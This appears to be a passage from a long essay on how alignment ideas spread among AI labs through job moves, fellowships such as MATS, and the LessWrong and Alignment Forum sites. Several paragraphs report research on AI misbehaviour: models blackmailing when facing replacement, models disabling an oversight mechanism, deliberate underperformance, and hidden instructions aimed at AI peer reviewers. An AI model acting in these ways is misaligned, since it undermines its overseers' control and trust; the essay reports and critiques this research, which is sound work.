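Leike's career is better evidence that researchers carry ideas between labs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written while he was at DeepMind, proposed extending the 2017 method to tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, by having AI systems trained on easier tasks help people evaluate the work of more capable ones. Leike joined OpenAI in 2021, and the superalignment team he led there from 2023 aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research itself. When he moved to Anthropic in May 2024, he said he would "continue the superalignment mission"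 with a new team that would work on helping people oversee AI, training strong models with weak supervisors, and automating alignment research.

Leike's statement is a first-hand account of a research agenda moving with the person who held it. It also concerns an assumption that several labs now share, that AI will help do the alignment work. But Anthropic had published research in 2022 on helping people oversee AI, well before Leike arrived, so it was probably hiring someone who already agreed with it. His arrival may have strengthened the belief there more than it introduced it.

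### Schulman's three labs

Like Leike, John Schulman has changed labs twice. In 2015 he had an offer from DeepMind worth $250,000 a year, but he helped found OpenAI instead. The 2017 paper, which he did not co-write, used his trust region method to train simulated robots, and OpenAI later used the method's successor in preference training.

Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, after which three of OpenAI's 11 original founders remained (Fortune, 2024). He told colleagues that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and he denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. Leike had made the same move about two months earlier but blamed OpenAI's priorities, so knowing where a researcher moved does not reliably show why.

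Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about six months. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* reproduces a message in which he praised Anthropic's research environment and said he had found another opportunity "extremely compelling." That opportunity was at Thinking Machines, where he became chief scientist. The company's first product, Tinker, helps researchers and developers fine-tune openly available language models, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Schulman has also published work on fine-tuning at Thinking Machines.

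He appears to have brought his expertise with him. It is unclear whether he also changed anyone's assumptions about alignment, and no public account credits him with doing so. Anthropic was already using preference training when he arrived, and six months is a short time to redirect a large lab.

### What economists have found about spin-offs

Economists studied companies founded by a rival's former staff long before AI labs existed. In *Entry by Spinoffs*, Klepper and Sleeper (2005) used records of every company that entered the laser industry from its beginning through 1994. They compared the products of spin-offs, whose founders had worked for another laser maker, with those of the parent firms. The spin-offs tended to start with kinds of laser that their parents already made. Klepper and Sleeper concluded that founders inherit technical and market knowledge from the parent, and that this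 knowledge shapes the new firm from the start.

Klepper and Thompson (2010), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, tried to explain why people leave firms to start their own. In their model, the people who run a firm disagree about the best strategy because they have different information. One of them quits when the disagreement is large enough that the expected gain from pursuing their own strategy exceeds the cost of starting a company. Klepper and Thompson used this model to explain patterns from earlier studies of several industries, such as the tendency of leading firms to produce more and better spin-offs.

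Both findings fit Anthropic quite well. Its founders had built GPT-3 and went on to build more large language models, much as a laser engineer might start with a familiar laser. They also disagreed with OpenAI about what kind of company should develop AI. Ineffable fits with an adjustment, since Silver took up reinforcement learning, the specialty behind DeepMind's early fame, rather than the language models that now dominate DeepMind's business.

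The cost side of Klepper and Thompson's model may explain why foundings have become more frequent. Anthropic launched with $124 million, 6.5 times the average for a first major funding round according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021). Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024, Thinking Machines about $2 billion in 2025 and Ineffable $1.1 billion in 2026. When investors will invest that much in a team with no product, a smaller disagreement is enough to make leaving worthwhile for a researcher. The increase in new labs therefore does not prove that serious disputes are becoming more common.

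The comparison is limited because the laser study covered a whole industry, including forgotten companies, whereas the seven AI labs here are famous and were chosen for where their founders had worked. This sample cannot show that leading labs produce more spin-offs than other companies do. The model also deals with disagreement over strategy, while Amodei says he could have lived with disagreement if he had trusted his bosses. Finally, economists measured products and business success, but not whether a spin-off repeats its parent's mistakes, which is what matters for common-mode failure.

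Founders have a reason to change whatever they quarreled about at their old lab, but little reason to revisit the rest. If they left over who was in charge, the new lab may have quite different governance from the old one but nearly the same technical assumptions.

### What founders kept and what they changed

Anthropic's founders brought from OpenAI the belief that fairly simple training methods produce steadily more capable models when developers add computing power and data. Dario Amodei described this belief in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He and his future co-founders had measured the trend at OpenAI when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and they expected it to continue at costs of billions. He said OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed. After the split, both companies set about building larger models.

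The founders also kept preference training, although Anthropic soon added a written set of principles and used an AI model for some of the judging. They departed further from OpenAI's practice by setting up a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider its social purpose, and by funding interpretability research for years when it had no commercial value. Amodei says that shortly before ChatGPT came out, they also held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because they were unsure how safe it was and did not want to start a race.

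Some of these differences didn't last, because other labs copied them. In September 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which commits it to stricter safeguards as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI issued a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind issued one eight months after Anthropic's. Amodei takes this as proof that a company can lead by example, and he may be right. He also told Bloomberg that Anthropic and Hassabis "swap safety ideas all the time." Such exchanges are useful when the ideas are sound, but they also mean that a new lab with a different approach can become more like its rivals without anyone changing jobs.

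OpenAI differed from Google more in its organization than in its research. Sutskever brought with him from Google a confidence in neural networks that the company shared, but the non-profit structure was new. Safe Superintelligence is too secretive to judge. Kahn and Goldman noted in January 2026 that it had not yet released a model and had said almost nothing about what it was building.

Of the seven labs, Ineffable has announced the sharpest technical break. Its investors Huang and Lin summarize the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." Investors tend to exaggerate how new a company's approach is, and Silver still relies on the reinforcement learning he practiced at DeepMind. But a system that never learns from human writing could not acquire its values by reading a constitution, at least not the way a language model does, and it might avoid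 flaws in how language models learn from text. It would still need a reward to maximize, and someone at Ineffable will have to decide what that reward should be. The difficulty of making that decision led Christiano and colleagues to ask people for their preferences.

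## MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program

Junior researchers often form their views about alignment in a fellowship, which pays them for a few months of research under an experienced mentor. The best known is MATS, a nonprofit program whose initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. Their mentors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a fellow can learn one lab's approach and then take a job at another. Anthropic and OpenAI also run their own fellowships.

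### From application to job

MATS chooses the mentors first. For the winter 2024–25 round, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had room for only about 80. Twelve advisers from lab safety teams, research nonprofits, think tanks and funders rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10. It also took some who averaged between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research, partly in case its advisers were biased.

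Fellows apply next. For summer 2026, MATS offered mentors from the three labs and from groups such as the UK's AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The numbers at each stage come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
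| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

An AI model does the first screen, which removes people who clearly fall short. AI models then grade the remaining applications against written criteria. Most applicants choose the empirical track, which means running experiments on AI models, and there the grade is

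Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Before adding up the score, MATS multiplies the research mark by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matches the projects on offer. For an applicant from a distant field, a research mark of 80 out of 100 counts as 48, which lowers the total by 16 points. The rule makes sense if fellows have only 12 weeks to produce something, but it also favors people who already work on the mentors' topics.

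About 600 applicants in the empirical track reach the mentors, and the other tracks bring the total to 804. Each mentor's group tests or interviews the applicants it is interested in and ranks them. The highest-ranked applicants get offers, and in summer 2026 another 63 went on a waiting list.

The fellows then spend 12 weeks on research in Berkeley or London. The autumn 2026 round lasts 10 weeks and is the first under a new schedule of three rounds a year (MATS, 2026). Fellows get $1,250 a week, another $2,000 a week for computing, help with housing and a research manager who keeps the project on track. More than 80% then win a place in an extension of 6 to 12 months.

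Many fellows finish their papers during the extension. In the 2024 version, MATS asked for a mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a research plan, which alumni and contractors judged. It accepted 36 of 50 applicants, and about three quarters of those accepted published their results in some form. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan doing so within five months. Three of the 18 people who answered the follow-up had no job.

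That was a small group at an early date. But MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations hired very selectively because they had too few senior researchers to supervise new ones. A newcomer with a paper and a well-known mentor's recommendation has a large advantage in that market.

### The labs' own fellowships

Anthropic started its fellowship in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that safe AI development should "incorporate a diversity of perspectives" and that its own mentors would lead the projects. The program now lasts four months and has had more than 200 fellows. Built In reports that the fellowship pays $3,850 a week, about three times the MATS stipend, although MATS also covers housing.

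Mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and develops it with the mentor. Fellows do not need a doctorate, earlier work in machine learning or published papers. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship. The research questions have to fit Anthropic's overall priorities, but fellows can also find failures that other labs' models share. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models from several labs into simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, models from different labs resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail.

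For Anthropic, the fellowship also serves as a long job trial. By December 2025, 40% of the first cohort had joined the company full-time, according to a company post described in Blockchain News' *Anthropic expands AI fellowship* (2025). The figure is now over 35% across past cohorts, so the rate has held up fairly well as the program has grown. At 35%, Anthropic would have hired about 70 of the 200 fellows, though some may not have finished yet. Anthropic says it has helped many more work on safety elsewhere but gives no number.

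OpenAI has a newer and more limited equivalent. It announced a pilot in April that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, so there are no outcomes yet (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI staff mentor the fellows, who get computing support but no access to the company's internal systems. Fellows can work at Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that also houses other fellows. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams.

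Google DeepMind supplies mentors to MATS, and in 2024 the program's extension fellows pitched their projects to DeepMind's safety researchers at its London offices. Anthropic has begun to recruit more senior people in a similar way. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a new Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

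### Where MATS alumni go

MATS says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active start-ups in the field. These alumni have had longer to find work than more recent graduates, and the program's website now gives 75% for alumni in general.

These percentages also depend on what counts as working in the field. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46%) responded. MATS reported that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but this combined 49% who had jobs or internships with 29% who were doing independent research. An independent researcher on a short grant has much less job security than a lab employee and much less influence over model training.

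The employer figures in a 2025 survey of MATS alumni can't be used to estimate how many work at frontier labs. MATS received 123 replies from volunteers, who were probably more engaged and successful than average, and broke down 106 of them by cohort. The cohort figures add up to about 101 people at AI safety organizations and about 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 would have to be at both. Some overlap is reasonable, because Anthropic could count as either, but the table also has all 18 people from the most recent cohort at a frontier lab, which is hard to believe. In the written summary, 50% to 80% or more of respondents work at safety organizations, but the lowest figure for any cohort in the table is 83%.

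Even an accurate placement rate would not show what the program achieved. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 AI safety talent programs, including MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and found that none had published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take part. She notes that 30% of the alumni in the 2024 survey would have joined MATS without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field without the program.

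Thomas-Walters proposes using the scores that the programs already give applicants to compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it, who are probably about as able. If those who got in were much more likely to be working on safety 18 months later, the difference could be credited to the program. Individual cohorts are small, so the programs would probably have to pool their data, and the result would apply to borderline applicants rather than the strongest ones. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly tries to get people into the field faster. He also resisted another commenter's idea of admitting people by lottery, because a poor match would waste a mentor's time. Thomas-Walters's comparison would not affect mentors because it would use past admissions decisions.

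The same comparison could test whether fellowships spread assumptions, though nobody has published such a study. A year or two later, MATS could ask fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place which alignment methods they expect to work. If the fellows agreed with their mentors much more than the other applicants did, the fellowship would be changing fellows' views. If the two groups gave the same answers, the program would mostly be selecting people who already agreed.

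### How large a share of the field

The number of people who pass through these programs is large relative to the size of the field. A 2025 estimate put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. If 75% of MATS's 631 participants are in the field, that would be about 470 people, equal to more than two fifths of the 2025 total.

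The true share today is lower, because the field has grown and the estimate left people out. It was based on staff at organizations known for safety work, with some guesswork about how many at each worked on safety, and it missed academics who do relevant research without calling it safety. It also put the number of technical safety researchers at Anthropic at only 40. If the company has since hired around 70 former fellows, that number was too low or is badly out of date.

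*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) found no reliable count of how many people work in the field in 2026. It projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships that year, about twice the previous year's estimate of the whole field. Most of them cannot be heading for jobs that existed in 2025. The people who choose among them, who at MATS are the mentors, therefore have a lot of influence over who gets to do alignment research.

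### What mentors select for and pass on

Kidd calls mentors MATS's "main client" and "the arbiters of fellow selection." But the application process begins to favor certain views before mentors see any applicants. In summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the program wants people who work on safety "for the right reasons." Mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants whose scores were in the top fifth and 3.8% of those whose scores were in the bottom fifth.

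This doesn't prove that mentors reject people who disagree with them, because most of the gap appeared before the mentors' review, and applicants who know the field well may both give the expected answer and do better research. The question is also about risks rather than methods, so someone could agree that misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still think preference training is hopeless. But if a test that rewards agreement with a reference order has any effect, the people selected will agree with that order more than the applicants did as a whole. MATS's analysis recommends keeping the test as "a cheap and effective screen."

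Recommendations are a second advantage for insiders. Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a reference from an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2% of the rest, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* Applicants with such references may be better prepared. The analysis still suggests showing this information to reviewers more prominently, which would make it harder for good researchers from outside to get in.

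Once the program starts, the mentor decides or helps decide what a fellow works on. Some alumni say they took on their mentors' views. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers" was the best part of MATS. Another described learning about the field as "an osmosis process" that included seminars, other fellows and parties. In that survey, 72% of alumni rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of other participants. A fellow may therefore pick up assumptions common in the Berkeley safety community even if the mentor doesn't hold them.

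After the program, mentors write references. When alumni were asked in 2025 how MATS had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer, so MATS's summary that connections and credentials dominate is true only if the last three are added together. Mentors' ratings of fellows don't help separate skill from agreement with the mentor. MATS (2026) found that mentors' scores on four separate qualities mostly rise and fall together, as if each mentor had one overall impression of a fellow. That impression could easily include whether the fellow shares the mentor's view of alignment.

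Nina Panickssery was a fellow under Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, in summer 2023. She then joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored several MATS groups herself. Johannes Treutlein worked with Hubinger in 2022, before either had joined Anthropic, and went there in 2024 to work on stress-testing alignment. Both may well have shared Hubinger's outlook before they applied, so their careers are better evidence that mentors' networks lead to jobs than that mentors change people's views.

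Thomas Larsen's account is closer to evidence of a changed mind. Before MATS he was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when it can't fully describe its world. He says he chose it because he liked math and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He developed one through MATS, and later moved into policy and forecasting. Larsen sees this as a clear improvement, though it also left one fewer person working on an approach that hardly anyone else was pursuing.

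Close contact with a lab can also lead fellows to question the methods it relies on. Meg Tong, a MATS fellow, co-wrote "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) with the Anthropic founder Sam McCandlish and others, and MATS features the paper. It found sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in all five leading AI assistants it tested. It also found that in the preference data used for training, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their judgments sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The paper directly tested the assumption that preference judgments are a sound training signal, and its results showed that the signal needs correcting.

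### Timaeus and Simplex

Some MATS alumni have founded groups with unusual research agendas. One of them, Jesse Hoogland, was also a fellow of Hubinger's, in a group that studied deceptive AI. During that time he became interested in how AI systems develop during training, and he went on to lead Timaeus, a research organization that studies this. Marius Hobbhahn, another of Hubinger's fellows, founded Apollo Research. Evidently, people mentored by a researcher at a frontier lab do not always want to work there or repeat the mentor's research. However, MATS chose these success stories for its website, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

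Most interpretability research examines a finished model. Timaeus studies how the model's internal structure forms, which it calls developmental interpretability. Its main tool is singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics developed by the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe. The theory starts from the fact that many different settings of a neural network's parameters can produce the same behavior. Some solutions occupy a much larger region of possible settings than others, and learning favors them for that reason. For a solution with average error L, the theory measures this with a number λ, which is lower for simpler solutions that more settings can produce. After n training examples, an ideal learner will favor the solution with the lowest value of

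n·L + λ·log n

With few examples, the second term matters more, so a simple but inaccurate solution can win. The first term grows faster, so a more accurate and complicated solution eventually takes over. If the more complicated solution's error is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 5, the switch comes after about 4,200 examples. Timaeus looks for similar sudden changes in real training runs. If they exist and researchers can interpret them, a developer might notice when a model acquires a dangerous trait, instead of searching for the trait afterward. The formula describes an idealized learner, though, and labs train their models by a different procedure, so Timaeus has to establish by experiment how well the theory applies to them.

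Simplex takes its ideas from computational mechanics, a field of physics that studies how much a system must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. A simple example is a machine that moves between hidden states and prints a symbol each time. The best predictor of those symbols tracks how likely each hidden state is, and mathematicians can calculate the geometric pattern these probabilities will form. In 2024, Simplex's founders helped to show that a small language model trained on such symbols contains that pattern in its internal activity. They could predict the pattern before looking for it, which is rare in interpretability. Nobody knows yet whether this works for a model trained on ordinary text, where the hidden states are unknown.

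MATS may have contributed to this variety. A Timaeus founder said in the 2024 survey that an agenda like theirs would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. MATS also has a theory track for work on the mathematical and philosophical foundations of alignment. In summer 2026, 36 of the 126 people who received offers had selected that track, but 107 had selected the empirical track, so many of the 36 had probably selected both.

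Founders still need money, and they have few funders to choose from. Żurek thinks well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Joe Carlsmith worked before he joined Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also donated to MATS in 2024. A group can avoid the labs' research priorities and still depend on one funder's view of what is promising.

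Timaeus and Simplex are more independent of the labs in their methods than in their basic assumptions. Like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, both expect that studying a model's internals will help make it safe. A theory from another field might catch something important that the labs' present tools miss, but if knowledge of a model's internals doesn't help, all four will have been wrong. Timaeus and Simplex are also very small, with eight people at Timaeus and two at Simplex in the 2025 estimate.

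## LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Anyone can read LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers argue about alignment, whereas a fellowship reaches at most a few hundred people a year. Staff of rival labs comment on each other's work there, as Boaz Barak of OpenAI did in a post about Claude's constitution. An assumption could spread through these sites to several labs without anyone changing jobs.

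Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a forum about reasoning and decision-making. He had already founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early center of research on the dangers of AI, and many alignment researchers came to use LessWrong as their meeting place. The LessWrong team opened a trial version of the Alignment Forum in July 2018 and launched the site that October. The new forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, an entry on another community site.

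The AI Alignment Forum's founders wrote in its launch post that two decades earlier they might have started a journal, but they thought a website could provide faster and more thorough peer review. The labs had their own blogs, but no site hosted discussion among the 50 to 100 people who, by the founders' count, then worked in the field.

### How the sites work

Every post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. A LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work directly. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* promises them a decision within three days and at least a one-sentence explanation if the post is rejected. The post is public on LessWrong during the review.

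Each site keeps its own karma score for each user, based on the votes their writing has received. On LessWrong, votes from users with more karma also count for more, on a scale given in a guide by the user jimrandomh and others. An ordinary vote is worth 1 point from a newcomer and 2 from someone with 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 6 at 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000.

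Giving users with more karma stronger votes prevents a crowd of new users from taking over whenever a topic becomes popular. But users earn karma by writing things that other users like, so the people whose views are already popular have the most influence over what readers see. If readers upvote whatever they agree with, the system rewards common opinions. LessWrong tries to limit this by letting readers mark agreement with a comment separately from its quality.

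Membership of the Alignment Forum is much harder to get. The FAQ says that a job in alignment is not enough, "even if you are doing really great work." A researcher will probably be invited only after several existing members are excited about their work. New members are meant to be people whom current members trust, because members act as curators and can promote other people's posts.

The post *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* warned that this would damage the field's standing among academics. It claimed that candidates for professorships were already avoiding the subject in job talks for fear of losing an offer. The defense, in a comment on the FAQ, is that researchers need a place where nearly everything is worth their time, "even at the expense of some false negatives," meaning good work left out. Some of that work will start from premises the members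 reject. It still appears on LessWrong, so members have more control over how prominent it is than over whether people can read it.

### How much lab staff use them

There seems to be no public count of how many posts, comments or visits come from each lab's employees. The best evidence of their involvement is how the founders set up the Alignment Forum. In 2018 they planned to appoint a moderator from each of OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and to let those moderators invite colleagues. By 2021 a board that included representatives of major alignment organizations oversaw the site's main decisions.

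The founders also asked 34 early users to rate what they wanted to read on a scale from 1 to 5. Theory of the kind done at MIRI and Berkeley scored 4.4, machine-learning research typical of OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety teams scored 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions scored 4.1. These users wanted to follow more than one approach and to discuss beliefs that rarely appear in papers. But the survey is eight years old and covered only people invited to the trial.

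By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day. These totals don't show what share lab staff wrote, and a count by employer would still miss people who read the site but cannot post freely. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, around 2022 companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what staff could publish and post online.

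### How ideas spread from the forums

"Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (*First Monday*, 2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, examines how people who worry about catastrophic AI maintain a common outlook. An epistemic culture is a community's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. She wanted to see how the money would affect a community that was already close-knit and well placed to have influence.

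The method was descriptive. Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's activities in four settings, which the summary from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, lists:

1. Online community-building, through web forums and career advice.
2. Forecasting, such as predictions of when AI will match people.
3. Research papers on AI safety.
4. Prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions the organizers have chosen.

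They use an imaginary computer science student to illustrate how these can work together. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, and finds the forums. Discussions there lead to a job building language models at a technology company, and the student spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the forums. This person would bring the community's assumptions into a lab without having worked at another one. The story is plausible but a composite, and the study did not measure how many lab employees followed such a path.

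Some of what Ahmed saw suggests that people can take part in the community without adopting its beliefs. Computer science professors accepted grants from Bankman-Fried's fund to free themselves from teaching and thought of them as ordinary research money. Others wore clothing with the logos of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. They told Ahmed they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. She also found forum users advising one another to play down their links to the movement, which makes its influence harder to trace.

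### The charge of insularity

An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that safety researchers have cut themselves off from outside scrutiny. It cites their shared funders, their concentration in a few cities and their habit of publishing outside peer review.

The main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. It also funds Transformer. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed raises a similar concern about journalism, saying that philanthropic money places journalists in major newsrooms and that some arrive already sharing the safety community's views.

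The funding has become more varied, however. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data set of 323 events up to June 2026, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It attributes $159 million to the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million to ARIA, a British research agency. It also records 24 new organizations in 2024, the most in any year, though the data set covers recent years in more detail. More funders don't necessarily bring more independent ideas, since the AI Security Institute also supplies mentors to MATS.

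Most people in the field live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, often among friends who work at the labs or for the funders. Transformer warns that people in such a small circle may mistake groupthink for truth. These ties also make hiring and collaboration easier. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Hiring people he knows saves him time but makes it harder for someone with an unfamiliar approach to get a first chance.

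Researchers avoid journals and conferences mainly because publishing there is slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Peer review in machine learning also works poorly. It is unpaid and laborious, and some reviewers use ChatGPT to do it. ICML, a major conference, has condemned this and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win over AI reviewers. Most researchers in the wider field now post papers online before review anyway.

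These are good reasons not to treat a conference's approval as proof of quality. But David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places, and not all of them were about slow publication. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

The editors of the special issue that published Ahmed's own paper had contributors review one another's work, because earlier reviewers had objected to papers that criticized powerful people in computing. So these critics of the safety community also relied on sympathetic reviewers. That doesn't discredit their findings, but it supports the safety researchers' complaint that ordinary peer review can shut out unpopular views.

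The forums do host harsh criticism of the field. *What just happened?*, a post by someone sympathetic to the field, argues that no widely used definition of "alignment research" makes it reliably good for the world, and calls for new norms and ways to hold researchers accountable. Transformer also credits both sites with quick, detailed and good-faith arguments that are rare in academic publishing. But commenters can usually only question a lab's reasoning, because repeating its experiment may require a model that nobody outside the company can use.

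Firmer evidence shows that safety researchers seldom work with researchers in AI ethics, a neighboring field that deals more with present harms such as discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyzed co-authorship across more than 6,000 papers from the two fields. It found that researchers collaborated mainly within their own field and that the links between the two were fragile. This supports the charge that AI safety is closed off, but safety researchers who never work with ethicists may still disagree with each other about alignment.

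Some members of the community now plan to start a journal. *An Alignment Journal* says that respected alignment researchers will form the editorial board and that philanthropists will fund the journal, so funders "will naturally influence how the journal develops." The journal would provide formal review, but to provide outside review, the editors would also have to recruit people who do not belong to the community.

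### Chimpanzees and scheming AI

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how enthusiasm and weak methods misled research in the 1960s and 1970s, when several teams tried to teach human language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird." Her trainers, who had raised her like a child, took such moments as evidence of real language.

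Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for the same from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But he recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeated a few words, such as "give," "orange," "me" and "eat," with no grammar. Terrace proposed that the animals had learned only that signing frantically brought food sooner. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

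Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They say researchers in the field rely too much on striking anecdotes, run too few control conditions and describe models in terms that imply a humanlike mind. They also distinguish between a model's ability to scheme and its tendency to do so.

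In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs," then let them discover that their developers wanted something else and that they could disable an oversight mechanism. Some models disabled it. Researchers would also have to run the test without the forceful instruction to tell whether those models were inclined to scheme or were just following it. In another study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. It did, and it answered correctly under different instructions. This shows that the model can underperform deliberately, but it is little evidence about whether the model is inclined to.

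The comparison is relevant to the forums because Summerfield and colleagues, in a passage that Transformer quotes, attribute most of these claims to "a small set of overlapping authors" who already expected very powerful AI soon. People who fear rogue AI may read too much into an ambiguous result, as the Gardners seem to have done with the signs made by Washoe, the chimpanzee they raised.

The analogy does not show that the scheming results are wrong. Summerfield and colleagues give reasons to expect scheming, such as that models learn from human writing that is full of deceit and that training with rewards often produces behavior nobody intended. The researchers ask for better methods because they take the danger seriously. AI experiments are also much easier to repeat than studies that involve raising a chimpanzee, provided the model is still available.

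Terrace, who exposed the problem with the ape studies, was an enthusiast inside the field. He changed his mind because he had kept a complete record and considered a more ordinary explanation. Summerfield and colleagues are not outsiders to AI safety either. A close community can correct its own mistakes, but it needs data that could prove its members wrong.

### Does a shared venue produce shared beliefs?

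As with fellowships, agreement on a forum could come from selection instead of persuasion. The Alignment Forum's members choose new members whose work excites them, and people seek out sites where others share their interests. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the sites' readers with similar researchers who don't use them.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, when the Alignment Forum had been running for more than four years. The experts disagreed about several basic questions.

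| View | Leaned toward it | Leaned against it |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| Catastrophe could come from a misaligned AI taking over | 7 | 2 |
| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |

The rows do not add up to 17 because not every interview covered every question. The sample is also narrow. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?*, a LessWrong post about the interviews, objected that most participants seemed to work for the labs, for Coefficient Giving or for groups close to it. Nobody from MIRI took part. The narrow sample makes the disagreement more informative here, because people with overlapping employers and funders still held different views, though it would be a serious flaw in a survey of the whole field.

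The participants agreed more about what to work on, and that kind of agreement could make several labs fail together. They were most excited about research on interpretability, testing models from the outside, and governance. The interviews did not ask about preference training or written specifications, so they leave most of the five candidate assumptions untested. When asked about the community's mistakes, some participants named insularity and too little independent thought. No newer survey seems to have repeated these questions, and opinions may have changed a good deal since early 2024.

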